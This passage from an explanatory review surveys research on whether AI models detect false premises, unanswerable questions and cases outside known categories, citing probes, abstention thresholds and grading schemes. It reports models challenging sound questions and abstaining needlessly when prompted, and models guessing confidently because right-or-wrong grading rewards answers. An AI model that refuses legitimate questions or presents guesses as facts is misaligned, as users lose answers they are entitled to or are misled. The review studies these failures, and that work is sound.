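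Reasoning also had different effects in the two studies. Arena found that turning it on reduced clear pushback in several families of models, possibly because training teaches models to solve any problem they receive. Sathyanathan and colleagues found that reasoning helped, perhaps because the false claims in their study were about facts a model could recall with more effort. A model has no stored fact about invoice fonts to recall, so the extra effort may go into constructing an answer.

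Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly rejected only 20% of the nonsense questions, yet with reasoning it contradicted 74% of Sathyanathan and colleagues' false claims. On *Cancer-Myth*, it corrected at most 43%. These results don't support ranking nonsense as the easiest kind of false premise and patients' mistaken beliefs as the hardest. The tests1 require different things of a model. To reject the invoice question, it mostly needs to be willing to tell the user that the question is senseless, and Arena suggests that developers can train this. To correct the bladder cancer patient, it needs specific medical knowledge and has to think of using it when the patient has asked only about recovery.

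A model could therefore learn to challenge strange questions without getting much better at noticing mistakes in ordinary ones. It is uncertain how far this applies to Claude Sonnet 4.6, because the *Cancer-Myth* results cover an earlier Claude model, and some of the gap between 91% and 43% may reflect progress between the two models. To tell whether a model is better at detecting false premises or just more willing to object, researchers would have to test it on both sets of questions and on sound questions that resemble each.

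## Recognizing cases that fit no known category

A program that sorts photographs into cats and dogs has no correct answer for a photograph of a fox. Most image classifiers of the early 2010s relied on the assumption that every image they were given would belong to a category in their training data. According to *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2024), Walter Scheirer and colleagues challenged this assumption in 2013 and introduced open-set recognition. An open-set program sorts cases into its known categories and flags those that belong to none of them.

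### Why a classifier can be confident about a fox

Many classifiers compute a score for each category and convert the scores to probabilities with softmax, the function that language models use for words. Suppose the cat-and-dog program gives these scores:

| Photograph | Cat score | Dog score | Probability of "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 2 | 5 | 95% |
| Fox | 1 | 4 | 95% |
| Aeroplane | −9 | −6 | 95% |

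The aeroplane's low scores indicate that it resembles neither animal, but the probabilities have to sum to one, so they depend only on the gap between the scores. The doctor lost the same kind of information by dividing by the denominator.

A strange case can even get a higher probability than an ordinary one. If the program has learned that a long snout means a dog, and an aeroplane's nose registers as an enormous snout, the gap between the dog and cat scores might be 6 instead of 3, which would make the probability of "dog" 99.8%. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) explains that training a classifier to tell cats from dogs doesn't require it to learn what distinguishes either from an aeroplane.

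According to *Managing the unknown* (2023), an ordinary classifier divides the whole space of possible inputs among its known categories, while an open-set classifier puts a boundary around each one. Scheirer and colleagues used the term "open space" for the region far from any training example. A category's open space risk is the share of the region assigned to it that lies in open space.

For example, suppose the dogs in the training data had snouts 8 to 12 cm long, and open space begins 1 cm outside that range. On a scale from 0 to 100 cm, the rule "anything over 7 cm is a dog" applies the label to 93 cm, of which 87 cm is open space. Its open space risk is 94%. The rule "7 to 13 cm" has a risk of zero, but it rejects a real dog with a 14 cm snout. The aim is therefore to find a classifier f that minimizes

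R_O(f) + λ × R_E(f)

where R_O is the open space risk, R_E is the error on the training data and λ sets their relative importance. A fox with a 9 cm snout passes as a dog under either rule, so a tight boundary doesn't help if the unknown case resembles a known one in every feature the program measures.

### Four ways to detect an unknown case

| Method | When it flags a case | What it assumes about the unknown |
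|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | No known category has a high probability | The classifier will be unsure about it |
| Distance | Its features are far from those of every known category | It differs in features the classifier has learned |
| Likelihood ratio | A broad background model predicts it better than a model of the known cases does | The background model describes it reasonably well |
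| Invented labels | It matches an added label better than the known ones | Someone, or a language model, can name something close to it |

A confidence threshold can't be used to distinguish uncertainty about which category is right from uncertainty about whether any of them is. A program that sorts photographs into cats and dogs flags a blurred photograph that could show either, because each category gets 50%, but it accepts a photograph of a fox when one category gets 95%.

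Distance methods usually measure how far a case is from the centre of each category, relative to how much that category's members vary. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Given one dog and one image from a known category, the distance method would correctly identify the dog as the unknown about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The network had only needed to tell cats from vehicles, so its features for cats and dogs overlapped. In larger networks, using only the most informative features improved detection by more than 10 percentage points on average. But choosing those features required examples of the unknown images, and the best features for one set of unknowns made detection worse for others.

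Another approach is to model how probable each image is and flag the improbable ones. However, Li, Lu and colleagues cite several studies in which such models gave unfamiliar images higher probabilities than familiar ones. This can happen because some images are easy to predict regardless of what they show. Suppose a model of pet photographs gives a dog a probability of 10⁻³⁰⁰ and a blank grey wall 10⁻¹⁰⁰, while a background model trained on all kinds of images gives them 10⁻³²⁰ and 10⁻⁹⁰. Dividing the pet model's probability by the background model's gives 10²⁰ for the dog and 10⁻¹⁰ for the wall, which correctly favours "pet" for the dog and "not a pet" for the wall. The background model supplies the likelihood that the catch-all hypothesis lacked, but a poor background model will give poor ratios.

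Invented labels turn the problem back into a choice from a list. In *Vision Also You Need* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a language model that can process images proposes categories outside the list, and the program scores each photograph by

S = highest probability of a known label − 0.25 × highest probability of an invented label

Suppose the added labels are "fox" and "wolf", and the fox photograph scores 5 on "fox" and 3 on "wolf". Softmax over all four labels gives "dog" 24% and "fox" 66%, so S is 0.08. A dog photograph that scores 3 on both added labels has an S of 0.73. The added labels don't have to include the exact answer, since "wolf" alone would take some probability from "dog".

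Xu and colleagues tested this with birds, cars, food and pets as the known categories, and images such as landscapes and textures as the unknowns. With a threshold that kept 95% of the known images, 5.8% of the unknown images were wrongly accepted using plain softmax probabilities, and 1.4% using invented labels. Simply keeping the information that softmax discards would have achieved most of this improvement, since only 1.6% were accepted using the highest raw score, without softmax or invented labels. The unknown images were also easy to recognize because a landscape looks little like a pet.

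### Grouping and naming new categories

A detector needs to flag a fox and a badger as fitting no known category, but it doesn't need to tell them apart. Category discovery goes further and sorts unlabelled cases into known categories and new groups, though someone still has to give the new groups meaningful names.

The usual way to score category discovery can hide failures to flag new cases. A program gives the new groups it finds arbitrary numbers, so the scorer matches its outputs to the true categories in whatever way yields the most correct answers. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Mismapping in Generalized Category Discovery*, give the example of a program that puts 46 images of a new category under a known one and 44 images of the known category in a new group. The program gets only 12 images from the two categories right, but the scorer swaps the two labels and counts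 90 as correct, even though the known category's label already had a fixed meaning. Prohibiting such swaps on a dataset of plant specimens lowered one program's measured accuracy on new categories from 38% to 13%. On several datasets with broader categories, it made little or no difference.

Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Semantic Grounding for Test-Time Discovery*, use a language model to name new categories. Their program assigns an image to a new category if its similarity to every category so far is below a threshold. The language model then suggests names, using a prompt that lists the known categories the image most and least resembles, along with details such as colour and texture. The program keeps the name closest in meaning to the most similar known categories. This filters out implausible suggestions but also favours names similar to those of known categories,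 which could be a disadvantage when the new category is very unusual.

### Missing from the list or new to the model

A program trained only on cats and dogs has had no examples of foxes to learn from. A language model given the list "cat, dog" in a prompt was probably trained on thousands of descriptions of foxes, so it only has to detect that the list omits a category it has already learned. This is usually easier than recognizing a category that was absent from its training.

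Miller and colleagues redefined open-set recognition for models that compare images with written labels, so that a case is unknown if its category is absent from the list the model is given. They tested six such models on 50,000 photographs from 1,000 categories, once with every label available and once with the right one removed. A threshold that accepted 95% of the correct answers also accepted 53% to 69% of the answers given when the right label was missing. Raw similarity was worse than softmax at identifying unknown cases, the reverse of Xu and colleagues' result. One likely reason is that a photograph of a dog whose breed is missing from the list is still very similar to the labels for other breeds, but softmax splits the probability among them.

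*Benchmarking candidate coverage and rejection policy transfer in typed decision models* (2026) points out that removing a known label does not create a naturally novel case. To test whether a model can recognize something new to it, researchers need to know what was in its training data or use categories that appeared after it was trained. Liu, Cheng and colleagues' "unknown" images were new only to the last stage of training, because their program is built on CLIP, a model that had already learned from a huge collection of captioned images.

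*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) gave language models 16 document categories and documents that fit none of them. Depending on the prompt, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen 3 32B rejected 37% to 64% of the documents, while Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral 7B rejected 3% to 20%. This tests whether a model can detect that a document fits none of the listed categories, not whether it can recognize a kind of document it has never encountered. The study did not measure how often the models rejected documents that did fit a category.

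### Requests outside a fixed list

Banking and travel assistants often sort each request into one of a fixed set of intents, such as "account balance". Rodrigues and Vas (2026), in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, compared Claude Haiku 4.5 with RoBERTa, a small, older language model they trained on labelled examples. They gave Claude only the list of 150 intents and allowed it to answer that a request was out of scope. The test contained 4,500 requests that matched an intent and 1,000 that did not.

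Claude flagged 85.6% of the out-of-scope requests, compared with 58.1% for RoBERTa. The study's combined scores imply that Claude also wrongly flagged about 158 of the in-scope requests (3.5%), while RoBERTa wrongly flagged about 11 (0.2%). Which is better depends on how common out-of-scope requests are. If 100 out of 10,000 requests were out of scope, Claude would catch 86 of those 100 and raise about 350 false alarms, while RoBERTa would catch 58 and raise about 24.

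A prompted language model also lets you change the list of labels without retraining. Rodrigues and Vas trained RoBERTa on half of the intents and tested it on the other half. It scored 0% because it couldn't output the new labels, while Claude scored 94% when the prompt listed them.

*Agentic Clustering* (2026) suggests that a model can catch most out-of-scope requests with fewer false alarms. It used the same requests, but language models devised the categories, and the "Out of scope" label was reserved for text "genuinely outside the taxonomy, not just a poor fit". The classifier flagged 891 of the 1,000 out-of-scope requests and wrongly flagged 96 of the 4,500 others (2.1%). It raised some of these false alarms because it read indirect requests literally. For example, it took "sorry i missed that" as an apology, when the user wanted the assistant to repeat something.

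### Withheld faults in oil wells

In *An Explainable LLM Agent Layer for Open-World Anomaly Detection in Oil Wells* (2026), Lopes, Vieira and colleagues tested whether a language model could recognize when a fault matched none of the descriptions it had been given. Qwen 3.5, with 397 billion parameters, received profiles of known faults and a numerical summary of readings from two pressure and two temperature sensors. The researchers withheld two profiles at a time, covering all 15 pairs of six faults, and also withheld a seventh fault. The model flagged 548 of 611 recordings of withheld faults (89.7%) as new.

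| Withheld fault | Flagged as new | Most consistent name |
|---|---|---|
| Safety valve closes by mistake | 99 of 99 (100%) | Downhole isolation event with wellhead depressurization |
| Sudden restriction in the production choke | 67 of 70 (95.7%) | Downhole telemetry loss with dual pressure surge |
| Mineral scale in the production choke | 166 of 175 (94.9%) | Downhole telemetry loss with wellhead pressure buildup |
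| Hydrate (an ice-like solid) in the production line | 56 of 61 (91.8%) | Flow restriction with thermal cooling and telemetry loss |
| Severe slugging (surges of liquid and gas) | 103 of 123 (83.7%) | Production rate surge with cyclic pressure decline |
| Abrupt rise in water and sediment | 51 of 72 (70.8%) | None: 51 different names |
| Hydrate in the service line | 6 of 11 (54.5%) | None: 6 different names |

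This experiment cannot provide a false-alarm rate, because every recording came from a withheld category. The closest evidence is a separate test in which the model judged whether proposed labels were valid. It rejected 49 of 149 correct labels (33%) and accepted 10 of 38 wrong ones. The 33% is not a false-alarm rate for novelty, because rejecting one label does not mean declaring that none fits. But even when the model had all nine fault profiles, its first choice was right for only 35% of recordings. It evidently did not always match known faults to their own profiles, which makes frequent false alarms plausible.

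The model named five of the seven faults fairly consistently, but a consistent name can still be inaccurate. "Isolation event" is a reasonable description of a closed valve, while "telemetry loss" only means that the sensors stopped reporting. Sensors often failed at the start of a fault in this dataset, and the model used similar names for three different faults. Lopes and colleagues acknowledge that the 89.7% partly reflects detecting missing sensor data.

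The faults withheld from the prompt were not necessarily new to Qwen. It had no special training on oil-well data, but its training data probably included text about valve failures and hydrates.

### Agents whose environment changes

A category list or a rule can also become wrong while an agent is using it. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) gave language-model agents a series of decisions in settings such as healthcare and manufacturing. A hidden rule determined which of four actions was best, and the agents could test cases of their own to work it out. Partway through, without warning, the researchers replaced one factor in the rule and reversed the effect of another.

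Performance dropped immediately when the rule changed. The six models that had been doing clearly better than chance lost an average of 27 points on a scale where random choices score 0 and perfect choices score 100, and none fully recovered. The researchers also asked the agents to describe the rule before and after the change, and scored how well the differences between the descriptions matched the actual change. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 64%, GPT-6 Sol 48% and GPT-6 Luna 10%. Across the models, agents gave identical descriptions before and after the change in 36% of the eligible episodes.

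The agents knew all four families of possible rules from the start, and the new rule always belonged to the same family as the old one, so their hypothesis space always contained the true rule. They failed to return to possibilities they had been told about, which is a more basic problem than failing to think of a new one.

*When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on computer tasks that they carried out through a command line. The researchers secretly changed something that a successful solution had relied on, for example by making a folder read-only, and gave the agents no list of possible changes. Every changed task still had a solution. On one set of 140 tasks, the average success rate of seven models fell from 84% to 53%. GPT-5.5's rate fell from 97% to 75%, although the comparison favours it because the researchers kept only changed tasks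 that GPT-5.5 had solved at least once.

Agents that noticed the change often still failed to adapt to it. GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 both recognized that something was different in about 80% of attempts, but Grok 4.20 revised its approach in only 47%, compared with 78% for GPT-5.5. Weaker models more often repeated an approach that had already failed. Telling the agents about the change in advance recovered an average of 72% of the success rate they had lost, so they could usually handle the new conditions once they knew about them.

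Singh and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on a mixture of ordinary and changed tasks. Its success rate on new changed tasks was 28% to 30%, compared with 11% after training on ordinary tasks alone, and its performance on ordinary tasks did not meaningfully decline. The success rate on changed tasks rose to 38% when the model also had to state the purpose of each action during training, such as diagnosing a problem or revising a plan.

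## Whether models can report that their options are incomplete

A language model can detect a problem and still fail to mention it or act on it. Take the question "When did Sydney stop being Australia's capital?" A model might have three separate abilities:

- **Carrying** information about the fault, so that its internal computation differs from the one a sound question produces
- **Stating** the fault when someone asks whether the question has a false premise
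- **Acting** on the fault unasked, by correcting the premise instead of giving a date

A model can have one of these abilities without another. In Li and colleagues' experiment, small models' predictions shifted when their rules failed, but most of the models never chose to look for better rules. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models could detect unanswerable questions and still failed to abstain. A better prompt or more training might bring out information that a model has but doesn't state. If the model lacks that information, an instruction to report faults can only make it object more often.

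### How researchers measure what a model carries and states

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) uses two measures of a model's judgement about itself. P(True) is the probability a model gives that a particular proposed answer is correct. P(IK), short for "I know", is the probability it gives that it will answer a question correctly, before anyone has proposed an answer.

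P(True) has an advantage for incomplete lists because the values for different options don't have to sum to one. A model could give Sydney, Melbourne, Perth and Brisbane 5% each as the capital of Australia. Kadavath and colleagues also found that models were better at judging an answer after seeing several other answers they had produced. P(IK) is less specific because it should be low both when a model doesn't know the answer and when the question has no answer.

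To measure what a model carries, researchers often use a linear probe. As a model reads a question, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. The probe multiplies each number h by a weight w and adds up the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

Researchers choose the weights and the constant b using questions they have labelled as sound or faulty, then test the probe on new ones. A good result means the information is present in a simple form, but not that the model uses it. Some separate evidence suggests that models do use it. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) found that shifting hidden states in the direction associated with unanswerable questions made models abstain. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that internal confidence guides abstention, and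 that externally visible confidence is only a noisy, partial measure of it.

The usual score for all these measures is AUROC, the chance that a measure ranks a random faulty question as more suspect than a random sound one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect measure scores 1.

### Why confidence in an answer misses unanswerable questions

*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) tested five open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters on SelfAware. This dataset mixes factual questions with ones that have no settled answer, such as whether people invented mathematics or discovered it. Wagner measured the model's confidence in each answer from the probabilities it gave to the answer's words, and also trained a probe to recognize answerable questions.

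The table shows the average scores for Gemma 2 2B, in standard deviations from the mean.

| Type of question | Answer confidence | Probe's answerability score |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable, and the model was right | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Answerable, but the model was wrong | −0.23 | 0.86 |
| Unanswerable | −0.05 | −0.90 |

The model was about as confident on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones it got wrong. A confidence threshold would therefore remove many bad answers but would not distinguish between these two cases. Across the five models, classifiers trained on answer confidence had an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.84 for separating right answers from wrong ones, but only 0.54 to 0.67 for detecting unanswerable questions. The probes detected unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99.

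The probe might have grouped right and wrong answers together only because both were labeled "answerable" in its training. To check, Wagner trained another version without the wrongly answered questions. It still placed those questions close to the correctly answered ones.

A more serious problem is that SelfAware's answerable and unanswerable questions come from different sources and use different vocabulary. A classifier that used only word counts reached 0.87. Much of the probes' success may therefore come from differences in wording between philosophical questions and trivia.

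### False premises in real users' questions

Wagner's test on CREPE is more informative. CREPE's questions all come from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and about a quarter rest on a false premise. Wagner used 500 questions with false premises and 500 without. Word counts alone reach only 0.59.

| Measure | AUROC across the five models |
|---|---|
| Answer confidence, using a trained classifier | 0.50–0.58 |
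| P(True) | 0.54–0.58 |
| P(IK) | 0.54–0.66 |
| Asking whether the question has a false premise | 0.43–0.67 |
| Probes trained on SelfAware | 0.65–0.70 |
| Probes trained on CREPE | 0.69–0.78 |

The models were almost as confident when they answered questions with false premises as when they answered sound ones. Asking them directly whether a question was sound helped only a little. Qwen2.5-7B gave an average probability of 93% for sound questions and 84% for those with false premises.

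For ordinary false premises, these models may encode only slightly more information than they can report. Probes trained only on SelfAware beat the best direct question by 0.02 to 0.06 on four models and did slightly worse on the fifth. Probes trained on CREPE did better than every direct question, but that comparison is less fair because those probes had learned from labelled CREPE questions, while the models had to judge each question without examples.

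### Checking premises only where a probe detects a problem

Wagner then tried to get two of the models to correct false premises, using 120 questions of each kind that were not in the probe's training data. With an ordinary prompt, neither model explicitly challenged any premise. Wagner then told the models to point out any false assumption instead of answering. In a third version, Wagner gave this instruction only for the 35% of questions that the probe scored as most suspect.

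| When the model received the instruction | Llama 3.1 8B: false premises challenged | Llama 3.1 8B: sound questions challenged | Qwen2.5-7B: false premises challenged | Qwen2.5-7B: sound questions challenged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 74% | 57% | 76% | 78% |
| On a random 35% of questions | 26% | 20% | 27% | 27% |
| On the 35% the probe selected | 42% | 14% | 41% | 16% |

The general instruction mostly made the models more willing to object, much as the precautionary prompt did on *Cancer-Myth*. In one false alarm, a model denied that the ointment Neosporin is an antibiotic. Choosing questions at random reduced both kinds of challenge about equally, so the improvement in the last row came from the probe's ability to tell the questions apart.

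For Llama, the ratio of justified to unjustified challenges rose from 1.3 to 3. With equal numbers of sound and faulty questions, the share of challenges that were justified rose from 56% to 75%, so Wagner overstates the improvement by describing it as roughly tripling the precision of the challenges. If only a quarter of questions had false premises, as in CREPE, the share would rise from 30% to 50%.

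The probe also left more than half of the false premises unchallenged, and a challenge can be wrong. When the models always received the instruction, an automatic check confirmed correct challenges to only 47% of the false premises for Llama and 61% for Qwen. The check may have missed some correct challenges with unusual wording.

### Faults that a probe was not trained to detect

A probe learns from labelled faults, so it may miss kinds of fault that weren't in its training data. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, using six open models of up to 31 billion parameters. The questions included mathematics problems that lacked a necessary number, questions about a passage that didn't contain the answer, and questions whose answers nobody knows.

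Probes transferred well between datasets with the same kind of fault, with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.97 between two sets of mathematics problems and 0.77 to 0.90 between two sets of questions about passages. Probes trained on SelfAware scored close to chance on one of the mathematics sets (0.46 to 0.57). But the difference between kinds of fault shrank in some models when the researchers removed the influence of vocabulary, so they left open whether models represent unknowable questions separately.

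Kamiński and colleagues also used probes to decide when four of the models should abstain. They trained each probe only on kinds of question other than those it was tested on. The models answered correctly or abstained when they should have on 32% to 43% of questions without help, and on 52% to 61% with the probe. A one-line instruction to abstain did better, at 58% to 66%.

The probe often ranked questions sensibly, but its threshold was wrong for new material. In two models, it triggered abstention on 94% to 99% of the mathematics problems and none of the questions about passages. Wagner's probe had the easier task of judging questions similar to its training examples. To use a probe on an unfamiliar kind of fault, someone would need to set the threshold without labelled examples of it.

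Better detection does not always improve the final answer either. In another test, users revealed a task's requirements over several messages, and a program signaled when the model should ask a clarifying question. Qwen3.5-9B completed 72% of the tasks when the program used the true labels for when information was missing, compared with 76% without any program. The researchers attribute much of the remaining difficulty to how models use the clarification they receive.

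A model that detects missing information can still overlook false information. In an example from *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026), a problem about 14 items gave no price. When the question added only that Jones was born in Ohio, the model said it could not determine the total. When the question mentioned a made-up price of $3, the model answered $42. That answer is reasonable if the user meant the price as an assumption. But in other cases, models claimed that a passage contained a figure that appeared only in the question.

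### Separate budgets for two kinds of error

A program can meet a limit on its overall error rate without detecting any unanswerable questions. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions are unanswerable, and a program answers all 1,000. If it also gets 95 of the other 950 wrong, its overall error rate is 14.5%, which is within a 15% limit.

Wagner therefore sets separate limits, or budgets, on two rates:

R_U = P(the program answers | the question is unanswerable)

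R_W = P(the program answers | the question is answerable but its answer would be wrong)

The program answers only if both the answerability score and the answer confidence are above their thresholds. Wagner limited R_U to 15% and R_W to 50%, and aimed to keep as many correct answers as possible within those limits. Wagner chose the thresholds on one set of questions and checked them on another.

The check allows for chance in a small sample. For Llama, the program answered none of 41 unanswerable questions. If the true rate were 7%, a count of zero would occur about 5% of the time, so Wagner used 7% as the upper bound. The program also answered 3 of the 18 questions that Llama would have got wrong, which gave an upper bound of 38%. Both bounds were within budget.

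Llama gave only 16 correct answers on a third set of questions. The program kept 12 of them (75%), compared with 5 (31%) for a single confidence threshold. A classifier that combined both signals into one score kept 13, though it offers less control over which kind of error to reduce. The program with two thresholds met both budgets on only two of the five models.

For CREPE's false premises, Wagner used only the answerability threshold. Four models passed the check for a 15% limit on one kind of error, but they answered only 9% to 25% of the sound questions. The probe was too weak for them to meet this limit without refusing most sound questions.

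### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

A model may also detect its uncertainty and answer anyway because its training rewards answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* shows how this follows from ordinary grading. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, while a wrong answer or "I don't know" scores 0. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

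Abstaining scores 0, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing has a higher expected score whenever the guess has any chance of being right. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

If a wrong answer instead costs L points, the expected score is p − L(1 − p). Answering is better than abstaining only if

p > L / (1 + L)

The threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9. The paper recommends stating the penalty in the question so that a model can adjust to it.

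In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested a simple safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using 4,326 factual questions. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if it judged its answers inconsistent. The safeguard reduced errors but also lowered every model's accuracy. Gemini's accuracy fell from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard. When the question stated a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, the safeguard raised all four models' scores.

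The models abstained more often as the stated penalty rose, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering. This is good evidence that frontier models of late 2025 were overconfident about facts.

### What grading cannot fix

OpenAI wrote in its summary of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that hallucinations are avoidable because models can abstain when uncertain. That doesn't help if a model is confident because it never considered the right answer. The doctor who was 91% sure of a drug reaction would answer even if a wrong answer lost 9 points, because 91% is above the 90% threshold for answering. The doctor would expect to gain 0.1 points but would lose 9, because the patient has a tick-borne infection.

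Grading could still help over many questions. If some tests omit the right answer and penalize every wrong choice, a model could learn to reserve some probability for the catch-all. Suppose it learns that one list in five is incomplete and applies that rate regardless of how well the listed causes fit the evidence. It would lower its 91% confidence to 0.8 × 91%, or about 73%, and would then abstain at a penalty of 3 without thinking of the missing disease.

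Ordinary right-or-wrong grading can reward a model for rejecting a list of wrong options, without added penalties. The graders need to know that every option is wrong and count "none of these" as correct, and the test also needs to include lists that contain the right answer.

However, no scoring rule can correct a mistake that the graders share. If they haven't thought of a tick-borne infection either, they will mark "drug reaction" as correct and reward the doctor's error. Changing the grading can therefore teach caution about omissions that someone later discovers, but it can't reveal an alternative that no one has thought of.

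### When the answer format leaves no room for doubt

A response format can also prevent a model from reporting uncertainty. In *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it*, Porcedda (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. The test had 365 questions based on 92 problems, and each gave enough information to calculate the exact probability that a claim was true.

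When Jev had to choose between "True" and "False", its probabilities were often far from the correct ones. Porcedda found that they looked as if Jev had an additional "uncertain" share and discarded it. In one example, the shares are 40% true, 23.3% false and 36.7% uncertain. Removing the uncertain share and rescaling the others gives

0.400 / (0.400 + 0.233) = 63.2% true

Porcedda measured accuracy by overlap, which is 1 minus the difference between the model's probability and the correct one. The median overlap was 0.771 for the original choices and 0.903 after a correction that reversed the supposed rescaling. It reached 0.978 when Porcedda kept the uncertain share and gave a range of probabilities, here 40% to 76.7%. This last score is more lenient because any correct probability inside the range counts as a perfect match.

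The correction is useful, but it is weak evidence that Jev has a hidden "I don't know". Porcedda fitted and scored the correction on the same benchmark, and acknowledges that the results don't establish how Jev works internally. Jev was also fairly accurate when asked directly for the probability of a claim, with an average overlap of 0.918. That format also has only two outcomes, so a forced choice between two outcomes can't be the whole explanation. And since "True" and "False" cover every possibility in these problems, the results concern uncertainty between two listed options rather than a missing option.

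### What tests of frontier models add

Outside researchers usually can't probe the leading closed models because they lack access to the hidden states. The public evidence on these models therefore covers only their answers and actions, and it is mixed. Some newer models reliably rejected Yang and Wang's impossible engineering designs, but a model can seldom detect a false premise by calculation.

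*Honesty & Hallucinations* reports that Claude Mythos Preview rejected 80% of the false premises in a harder version of Anthropic's test, compared with 76% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 57% for Claude Haiku 4.5. These rates don't show how often the models rejected sound premises.

A model that knows more is not necessarily better at recognizing when it should decline to answer. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Claude Fable 5 came first for factual recall on the AA-Omniscience benchmark, but 15th on a measure of how well models admit ignorance instead of answering wrongly. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions it had to answer from memory. Mythos 5.1 gave more correct answers but also more incorrect ones, and its net score was slightly lower.
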